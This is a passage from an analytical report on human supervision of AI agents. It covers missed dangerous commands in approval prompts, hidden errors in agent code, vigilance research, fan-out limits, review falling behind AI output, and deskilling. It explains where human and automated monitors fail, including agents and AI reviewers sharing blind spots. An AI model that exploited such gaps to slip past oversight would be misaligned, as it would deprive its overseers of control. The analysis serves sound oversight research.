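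Approval prompts can still work when the user is away, because the assistant can wait for an answer. The writer might find eight requests at breakfast. She would be fresh, but so were the testers early in their sessions, and they still missed most of the dangerous commands. Claude Code's users can also compare an action with the task they set, whereas she may be hearing about the task for the first time. Anthropic warns that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. In fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it, people may not move from approval to monitoring in the same way.

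### Reviewing finished code

The closest evidence on reviewing work afterwards comes from the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. In 71 usable task attempts, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden error. The 36 participants fixed the error in 28 of these attempts, or 39%. The rate varied widely between the six tasks, which involved small programs for managing things like fitness classes and members' payments.

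| What the program should do | Hidden error | Errors fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge class times that overlap | Also merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Dropped members from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Report the current state of each machine | Kept the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
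| Put a waiting list in order | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Combine duplicate labels | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Add up members' charges | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

Detection ranged from 8% to 75%, while average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. People were slightly more confident about the overlapping classes, where 11 of 12 submitted faulty code, than about the labels, where half found the error. A manager would therefore have learned very little about whether the code worked by asking people how sure they were.

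It would have been better to ask people how thoroughly they had checked. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden error and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking almost one point higher, out of five, for the task where they fixed the error. But the ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than people who gave low ones. An assistant that asked for such a rating would need to know how its user usually answers.

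On-screen activity was also a poor guide to whether participants found the error. Those who found it spent about 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking, while those who missed it spent 43%. How much participants typed and how far they moved the cursor made no clear difference. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished successful reviews from failures.

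In 23 of the 71 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. A self-check can help, but an agent that misinterpreted a requirement when writing the code may repeat the mistake when checking it.

Programmers with more expertise fixed more of the errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This is a concern for people who use an agent to do work they can't do themselves, since they are the least likely to find its mistakes.

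The 39% detection rate is much higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the two aren't directly comparable. Dissanayake and colleagues gave people a written list of requirements and several minutes with each program, and the errors were often subtle. Anthropic's testers had to judge a single command that was plainly dangerous. Errors were also far more common in the programming study, where the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, so people had good reason to be suspicious. Dissanayake and colleagues warn that their results depend on the errors they chose. One of their participants said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort, and Anthropic's testers may have felt the same.

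### Vigilance, rare targets and complacency

Psychologists found similar failures long before AI agents existed. During the Second World War, Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. He had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes later experiments that also found people get worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they spend on a task. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement.

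It could explain why the testers' detection rate fell from 17% to 5%, but an approval prompt stays on the screen until the user answers, unlike a radar signal or the double step, which disappears in a moment. A tired user can still read the prompt, so she misses the danger only if she answers too quickly or fails to take in what she reads.

Alternatively, after 50 harmless prompts, the testers may have learned to expect the next one to be harmless too. The two explanations lead to different advice, because a break should help restore attention but won't change what the testers have learned to expect. Anthropic's experiment can't separate these explanations because the number of prompts and the time spent working increased together.

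What people expect to find strongly affects how well they search images. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed that people become much less accurate when their target seldom appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people in an artificial baggage-screening task missed four times as many targets when these appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in half.

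Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. HealthManagement's *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe in which specialists read the same breast images in two settings. They missed 30% of the cancers when cancer was as rare as it is in a clinic, and 12% when it was common. The cancers were the same in both settings, so the difference can't come from how hard they were to see.

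People may be even worse at detecting a specific kind of target that almost never appears. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, analysed millions of searches. Players of a screening game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An agent's dangerous actions also come in many kinds, so a user who has learned to look for deleted files may not be looking for a document that the assistant is about to share with the wrong person.

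People seem to miss errors partly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason they missed the rare ones. If this applies to approval prompts, a warning to "review carefully" will do little to help someone who has stopped thinking about the prompts.

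Reviewers may catch more errors when they have something to lose, and Anthropic's testers had no stake in the code. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal. But a target's frequency affected performance more than its reward did. This suggests that developers working on their own projects would do better than the testers, but would still miss a larger share of dangers when dangers are rare.

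Most other remedies have not helped much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists attempts such as having two people do the same search and forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was a burst of trials in which targets were frequent and people learned whether they had been right. It also made them report more targets that weren't there. A similar effect may explain why Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did better in the second round, after they had seen which of their programs had failed.

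All of this research on rare targets involves searching pictures, while an approval prompt is usually a line or two of text. Reviewers are more likely to struggle to understand what a dangerous command would do than to find it, so the size of the effect in baggage or breast screening can't predict its size for prompts. In both cases, people learn from experience how often the answer is "no", and put in less effort when it hardly ever is.

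Automation complacency is more likely when a machine is usually right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the evidence, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the machine for people's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people follow a machine's faulty advice or overlook something because the machine didn't alert them to it. Training and instructions did not prevent this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

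Their finding about practice seems to contradict the improvement in the programming study, but the programmers also had feedback. People who answer approval prompts all day rarely learn which ones they should have refused.

Competing tasks are a greater concern for background assistants than for Claude Code. A developer using Claude Code may watch it work because she has nothing else to do until it finishes. People get a background assistant so that they can do something else, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when people were busy with other tasks. If the writer's assistant asks to send an invoice while she is finishing an article, she will probably give most of her attention to the article.

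People monitor reliable machines less closely, so a more reliable assistant would make some of this worse, but it could still leave the user safer. Suppose a new version of the agent in the invented example proposed 1 dangerous action in 1,000 instead of 5. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of dangerous actions would let through 0.86 per 1,000 requests, down from 4.32. Even if she approved everything without reading it, only 1 would get through. But if she kept catching 13.6%, she would stop a dangerous action only about once every 7,400 requests, and after thousands of harmless ones she would have little reason to expect the next to be dangerous.

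## At what point can one person no longer supervise the work?

Careful checking takes time, and a user can supervise an action only if she has enough of it. She has to learn of the action, understand it, and stop or undo it before the harm is done:

time to learn + time to understand + time to stop or undo < time until the harm is done

The freelance writer has only one assistant, but her supervision can still fail in several ways:

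- On 12 January the assistant saves the wrong renewal date in its notes. She could correct it in a minute and has until 29 January to do so, but she doesn't hear of the mistake in time.
- An editor sends a revised contract at 9 am and wants an answer by noon. The assistant tells her at once and recommends accepting. She needs two days to get advice on a clause about film rights, so she has to accept or refuse without knowing what she would be giving up.
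- The assistant emails a client a reminder with the wrong sum and notifies her immediately. She spots the mistake within seconds, but the client already has the email.

None of these failures comes from having too many agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal framework for AI agents, similarly argues that their speed and volume strain accountability even when one person oversees one agent. Citing earlier research, it adds that human oversight is hardest to scale for tasks that are easy to do and hard to verify.

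An approval prompt gives the user more time by making the agent wait, provided the delay does no harm. But a waiting agent gets nothing done, and the user can deal with only one at a time, so the number of agents starts to matter once several are waiting.

### How many robots can one person run?

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of machines one person can keep usefully at work. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from neglect time and interaction effort. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is roughly how long a person must attend to the robot before she can leave it alone again.

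The share of a person's time that one robot takes up is the attention time divided by the whole cycle:

share = attention time / (neglect time + attention time)

If one robot takes a seventh of her time, she can run seven. Fan-out is therefore the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (neglect time + attention time) / attention time = neglect time / attention time + 1

Suppose an AI agent can work for 30 minutes before it needs 5 minutes of attention. Fan-out is 30/5 + 1, or 7. The user spends 5 minutes with each agent in turn and gets back to the first just as its 30 minutes run out.

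If supervising agents fills a writer's whole day, she has no time for anything else, which defeats the purpose of a background assistant. Even one agent working through an eight-hour day would take almost 69 minutes of her time, so she couldn't keep up with it if she wanted to spend no more than an hour a day on supervision.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots that searched mazes for targets. Eight people raced for prize money, each with 18 robots available. Each person kept an average of 1.5 robots active at once when the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 when they could bounce off obstacles, and 5.1 when they could plan a route around the obstacles they sensed nearby. The time a robot stayed active after a command rose in nearly the same proportion, as the theory predicts. In mazes with fewer obstacles, people kept 9.1 of the route-planning robots active.

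The experiments also exposed problems with the formula. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by giving robots random goals and letting them run until they got stuck. This overestimated how long users left robots alone, because users stepped in when they saw trouble ahead or didn't trust a robot to cope. Olsen and Wood switched to measuring how long robots actually stayed active between commands.

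Attention time also isn't constant. It includes choosing which robot to attend to, remembering what that robot was doing, solving its problem and giving a command. When Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots, people could keep more of them going, but the estimated effort for each interaction was about 40% higher at the slowest speed than at the fastest. A calculation that assumes five minutes per agent, however many there are, will therefore tend to overestimate how many agents one person can supervise.

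Published figures on how long AI agents run have a similar weakness. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. But auto mode asks for approval less often, so the agent would run longer even if its work were no better. The agent may also have needed attention long before it stopped.

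### Time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, pointed out that the original formula assumes a person who responds instantly. In practice, a drone that needs help may have to wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. They added this waiting time to the formula:

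fan-out = neglect time / (attention time + waiting time) + 1

In the invented case, 5 minutes of queueing and catching up for each agent reduces fan-out from 7 to 30/10 + 1, or 4.

To measure the delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person used one of four versions of the software, with three people per version. The versions ranged from a plain table of scheduled actions to a system that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

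Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed they needed attention. This lack of awareness caused 63% of all delay when there was little replanning to do and 72% when there was a lot. Under the heavier workload, including the waiting times lowered the estimated fan-out, the number of drones one operator can control, by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The most automated version had the smallest reduction, so operators lost track of drones even then.

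One version highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. An assistant that sends its user a steady supply of sensible suggestions could have a similar effect, though a drone simulation can't establish that it would.

A person returning to a drone also has to work out again what it was doing. Cummings and Mitchell included this in attention time because they couldn't tell from recordings of cursor movements when an operator had caught up. So even this experiment doesn't show how much time people lose to rebuilding awareness.

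The percentages are rough because there were only three people per version. The formula also counts time in a queue as if it used up the operator's attention, when it mainly uses up the drone's time. Cummings and Mitchell present their result as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones someone could control.

The unnoticed wait matters most for agents that run overnight. If an agent that needs attention every 30 minutes gets stuck soon after its user goes to bed, it may wait eight hours. With that wait included, the formula gives a fan-out of 30/485 + 1, or about 1.06. If she started seven agents before going to sleep, she wouldn't be supervising them.

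### Programmers with several agents

Programmers already work this way, and a few studies describe the experience. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes interviews with 14 developers who regularly run several coding agents at once on separate tasks. They found it a burden to coordinate and monitor the sessions, and they had to recover the context after interruptions. These problems match the delays in the drone experiment, although interviews with 14 people can't show how quickly the burden grows with each extra agent.

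Vorwerck describes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who usually opens three or four sessions and checks in when he needs to. The similarity to the fan-out of 4 in the invented case is a coincidence, since nobody has published his neglect and attention times. Zhou also left an agent running from 10 pm to 5 am and in the morning found three pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes that someone normally reviews before they join the main code.

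Zhou's team gives its overnight agents tasks with a measurable result, such as improving a score for the company's driving software, so the agents can check whether a change helped. When Claude reviews a colleague's code on Zhou's behalf, he approves each action. An engineer at another customer, Gusto, checks every step when the agent works on live systems. Anthropic chose these customers for publicity, so their success isn't evidence of typical results. But even these enthusiasts go back to checking by hand when a mistake would reach other people or be hard to undo.

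### Agents that find their own work

The fan-out formula counts agents because each robot or drone in these experiments worked on goals that someone had set. A background assistant may propose two things a day or sixty. If a user needs ten minutes to judge each proposal, six proposals take an hour whether they come from one assistant or six. For agents that create their own tasks, the number of decisions that reach the user is a better measure of workload than the number of agents.

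Decisions also start to pile up well before she runs out of time. In the standard model of a queue, items arrive at random and need varying amounts of time. The average wait before she starts on an item is

time per item × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of her available time that the items take up. With ten-minute items, the average wait is 10 minutes when she is busy half the time, 40 minutes at 80% and more than three hours at 95%. Earlier studies that Cummings and Mitchell cite found that operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

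Neglect time is also harder to define for these agents. A maze robot has a goal, so an observer can tell when it stops making progress. An assistant may do excellent work on something the user never wanted, or make a mistake that nobody sees. The writer's assistant could run for 17 days with the wrong renewal date in its notes and not appear to need attention. Anyone who measured its neglect time by waiting for visible trouble would conclude that it needs hardly any supervision.

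The maze also had only ten targets, and fewer robots were useful as the search neared its end. An assistant can always find another old email to answer or file to tidy, so the task itself doesn't limit the amount of work. The user needs another way to decide how much is worth doing.

### When unprompted work saves time

Unprompted work saves time overall only if it saves the user more time than she spends checking it, discarding what she didn't want and fixing errors she missed the first time.

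Suppose an assistant produces ten items in a week. The writer wants six of them, and each saves her 30 minutes. She spends 2 minutes discarding each of the other four. Each item she wants still has a 5% chance of containing an error she missed when checking it, which will take 60 minutes to repair.

| | If a check takes 8 minutes | If a check takes 25 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on 6 wanted items | 180 | 180 |
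| Checking them | −48 | −150 |
| Discarding 4 unwanted items | −8 | −8 |
| Repairing missed errors (6 × 5% × 60) | −18 | −18 |
| Net gain in minutes | 106 | 4 |

The assistant does the same work in both columns, so the difference comes entirely from how long each check takes. The gain disappears once a check takes about 26 minutes.

Changing the other numbers has less predictable effects. If the writer wants only three of the ten items and checks take 8 minutes, she still gains 43 minutes, because unwanted items are quick to discard. But if a missed error takes ten hours to fix instead of one, perhaps because she has to renegotiate a contract, she loses 56 minutes on average, even if she wants six of the items.

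Two minutes may be too low for an unwanted item, since the earlier research on interruptions found that people often took much longer to get back to their work. Checking an item the writer didn't ask for may also take longer, because she first has to find out what it is about. But time saved can understate the benefit. The forgotten invoice saved her no time, since she would never have written it, but it brought in her fee.

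The table also assumes that she checks everything. Suppose unchecked items have a 30% chance of an error, and a 25-minute check reduces that to 5%. If she checks nothing, missed errors take an average of 108 minutes to repair, and she gains 64 minutes. If she checks everything, she gains only 4 minutes, so on these numbers it makes sense for her to stop checking.

Her clients might prefer that she check the work. If each error also takes three hours of a client's time, clients lose an average of 324 minutes when she doesn't check and 54 minutes when she does. The hour she saves by not checking therefore takes four and a half hours of her clients' time.

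Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the whole economy around this problem in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that computing power and accumulated knowledge keep making tasks cheaper to automate, while the cost of verifying the results depends on human time and experience and falls much less. As the gap widens, more work becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Companies then have a private incentive to use unverified work while other people bear part of the risk.

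A payment reminder is easy to automate, and the writer can check it quickly against one invoice. Sorting her email is also easy to automate, but checking the result takes longer because she would have to read what the assistant dismissed. Catalini and colleagues suggest that early AI products succeeded with chat, images and short pieces of code because people could check these in seconds.

Their model offers a theory of why people might knowingly stop checking, but it doesn't measure how fast the gap is growing. It also depends on verification remaining expensive, and the same paper recommends investing in tools to make it cheaper. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) studies a smaller version of the problem. It assumes a researcher has a fixed amount of attention for overseeing several AI agents, and derives how to divide it between checking particular stages of the work and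 overseeing the whole project.

### Output and review in software companies

The best evidence on what happens when output outgrows review comes from one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double, within twelve months, the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer that were merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

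Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of this increase. After comparing developers with their own earlier output and adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues attributed an increase of about 46% to AI use.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that another person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

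Human reviews also became less thorough. The share of pull requests on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the extra human reviews were approvals without comment. The table below combines these percentages with the growth in volume, assuming both cover roughly the same period.

| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
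| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number of reviewers grew by half, so the number of pull requests each reviewer commented on hardly changed. He et al. found the same pattern for individuals: the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. This suggests that each person could carefully review only so much, and that the company got past that limit by reviewing less carefully or using software.

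The effect on quality is less clear. The merge rate and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed roughly stable. Perhaps the automated reviews worked, or the human reviews they replaced had not caught much. But these measures can miss security weaknesses, breakdowns and code that is hard to maintain. He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly.

The company was also unusually favourable to AI and did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the productivity gains as an upper bound. The company's pull requests normally had a human author, who may have read the AI's code before a colleague saw it, whereas a background assistant's proposal may reach its user before anyone has read it.

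*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a wider study of 224 organisations with AI projects, suggests that the same thing is happening elsewhere. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the typical rate for those with signs of AI was 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may come from a few very active people. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. It was only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

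*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Projects also approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people who had contributed little to the code than when they came from core members.

More code does not necessarily mean more software for people to use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each AI user with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI tools. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

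Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a launch. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it. At a value this far below 1, more code is a poor substitute for more human effort. If human effort stayed fixed, even unlimited code would increase releases by only a limited amount.

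This is an inference from the pattern of results. The study did not time the reviewers, so other causes could contribute. For example, developers may save their work more often when an agent writes it. The study also leaves out most internal company software. But data from four app marketplaces fit the same pattern, with more new apps and no increase in total use during the first three months after launch.

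Anthropic reports a smaller gain from reducing approval prompts. Among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison or whether it accounted for who chose to use auto mode. That could matter a great deal, because at the company He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than other developers before they adopted it. Anthropic's figure also excludes the time other people spent reviewing the extra work.

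### Checking more without reading more

These results would be less worrying if people could supervise more output from agents without reading more. Sampling, tests and automated checks can each make this possible, and already do in many companies.

Sampling works well for estimating how often an agent makes mistakes. If a user checks 60 random items thoroughly and finds no errors, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, whether the agent produced 600 items or 6,000. But those 60 items are only 1% of the 6,000, so on average she would catch 1% of the errors. That may be enough for misfiled receipts, which she can correct later, but she would probably miss a single bad contract.

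Once someone has put in the work of writing a test, software can apply it to every item with almost no further effort. This is why Nuro's overnight agents can try many changes without someone reading each one. However, a person has to decide what the test should measure, and code can pass the supplied checks and still be wrong, as in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Tests are even harder to prepare for an assistant that chooses its own tasks, because nobody knows the tasks in advance.

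Automated reviewers can check work that has no exact test. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check caught far more dangerous commands than people did, so adding human readers isn't always an improvement. The stable revert rate reported by He and colleagues gives some further support.

The main weakness of automated review is that the agent and its reviewer may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5% of items and an automated reviewer misses 10% of errors. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any type of error, 0.5% of items end up with an undetected error. But if half of the errors come from a misunderstanding the reviewer shares, and it misses all of those and 10% of the rest, 2.75% of items do, more than five times as many. Catalini and colleagues warn that this kind of overlap creates false confidence. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that monitoring can identify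 a problem without preventing it, so someone or something still has to be able to stop the action.

Even good automated checks leave the user with decisions about what she wants. Software can check every payment reminder against the invoice, the due date and the client's address, and she may never need to read another one for those details. But unless she tells it, the software can't take into account that she has decided to give one client more time because his business is struggling. That decision takes her a minute if she knows the client well, and she has to make it before the reminder goes out.

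She can turn some of these decisions into rules, such as never chasing that client without asking her. How much she has to supervise then depends less on how many reminders the assistant sends than on how often it does something her rules don't cover. One person could supervise thousands of payment reminders this way but might be unable to keep up with a dozen unfamiliar proposals a day.

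## Does handing over the work erode the skill needed to check it?

Proposals that no rule covers usually take the most knowledge to judge. When an editor offers the freelance writer new terms for her column, the writer has to know which are normal and which she should refuse. She learned this by reading her own contracts and negotiating her own fees. If her assistant takes over that work, she may slowly become less able to check it. Losing an ability this way, through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task, is called deskilling.

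### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, gave the classic reasons for expecting this. She wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants, and her argument runs as follows:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, which mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.
2. To take over, the operator needs manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to work out what has gone wrong.
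3. Manual skill deteriorates without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. A classroom course can't easily replace practice, because this kind of knowledge develops when people use it and see whether it worked.
4. The operator takes over when something unusual is happening, so she needs more skill than normal and has less.

Bainbridge expected the problem to grow with each generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand and could rely on what they had learned, but their successors would lack that experience.

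Even an operator who never takes over needs to know how the process should behave to notice when it misbehaves. If the company bought the machine because it makes better decisions than she does, she has no good way to tell which of its decisions to reject. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, since its operators get the least practice. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless managers were present, apparently because they wanted more practice than their employers allowed.

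The argument depends on three claims that researchers can test:

- People lose skills while a machine does the work, even if they are watching it.
- People who learn a job with the machine's help don't acquire the skills of people who learned without it.
- Checking the work takes the same skills as doing it.

If checking takes different skills, the writer could forget how to draft a contract and still spot a bad one.

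### Lost, never learned or not used

Someone who does badly without AI after a period of using it may have lost a skill, but there are two other explanations.

| Explanation | Example | What happens without the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| She lost the skill | A writer who negotiated her own fees for ten years no longer remembers what to ask for | She does badly until she has practised again |
| She never learned it | A new freelancer's assistant has handled every negotiation since she started | She has to learn from the beginning |
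| She has it but doesn't use it | A writer accepts the assistant's summary of a contract, but would spot the bad clause if she read it | She recovers once she starts reading contracts again |

To tell whether people have lost a skill, never learned it, or are just not using it, researchers need to know how they performed before they had the machine and whether they recover after it is gone. Few studies cover both. Research on airline pilots mainly concerns lost skills, and a trial with programmers mainly concerns skills people never learned. Two studies of doctors help to distinguish losing a skill from not using it.

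### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours, about three-quarters of that time in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a planned route. The researchers had them fly with different combinations of automatic systems and counted their errors.

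The pilots could still handle the aircraft, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) turned off. When the pilots flew the approach to the runway with both off, they kept to every assigned altitude and strayed from only 3 of 48 assigned speeds. During the earlier arrival phase, they strayed from the assigned speed in 15% of cases, compared with 8% on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

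The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, a skill none of them practised. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing and climb away, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Almost all of them still remembered how to operate the older radio equipment, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

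The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Faulty instrument | Noticed something wrong | Compared other instruments | Identified the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

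Almost every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many did not check the other instruments or act in time. The writer could likewise notice that a fee looks odd, but to do anything about it, she has to remember that the editor agreed to a higher rate last spring, or know where to look.

These results fit the claim that people lose cognitive skills while a machine does the work, but they don't prove it. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. Some pilots may never have been good at diagnosing rare faults. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar failures.

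Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, and the wandering accounted for about 30% of the differences in errors between pilots. The researchers suggest that pilots who follow what the computer is doing keep their skills, while those who "set it and forget it" lose them. However, they measured both the wandering and the errors on the same day, so a pilot who was merely distracted that day would show the same pattern without having lost any skill. If the researchers are right, attentive watching is a kind of practice, and people who use a background assistant get little of it because they don't watch most of the work.

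### Doctors with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then switched it on or off depending on the date. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

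Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower when the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

However, the centres' workload also rose at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out that the heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. He also doubts that doctors with an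 average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

Two further results make the drop hard to interpret. On days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% they found before AI was introduced. The difference was not statistically significant, but randomised trials have usually found that AI raises detection. The doctors may have become less careful even with AI's help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The drop without AI was also larger among the five female doctors, from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 male doctors, from 25.2% to 22.4%. Groups with unusually high scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large drops at the centres with the highest earlier rates.

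A newer trial tested what happens when doctors stop using the AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and recorded how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

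| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors did better while using it, but the researchers found no lasting gain after adjusting for differences between patients.

The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unassisted work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. If so, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but searched less actively on days without AI because they were used to waiting for its marks on the screen. In an eye-tracking study that both teams cite, doctors moved their eyes less when they had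 AI.

The Norwegian trial can't rule out a real loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is close to the Polish drop. Those doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may not have relied on it much. The trial didn't count polyps under 5 millimetres, where a loss might appear first. For the inexperienced doctors, two years of ordinary learning could have hidden some decline, and three of them performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

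*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, bases its discussion of lost skill on the Polish study and does not include the Norwegian trial. It treats the Polish result as a reason for more research, not as an established effect. The Polish team took the same view, calling their work "hypothesis-generating" in a published reply to letters about it.

### Programmers learning a new library

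The best evidence on skills that people never learn comes from a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). In the trial, 52 mostly junior software engineers completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, and the others had only documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on the library. The research came out of an Anthropic programme, so the company published a result unfavourable to its own kind of product.

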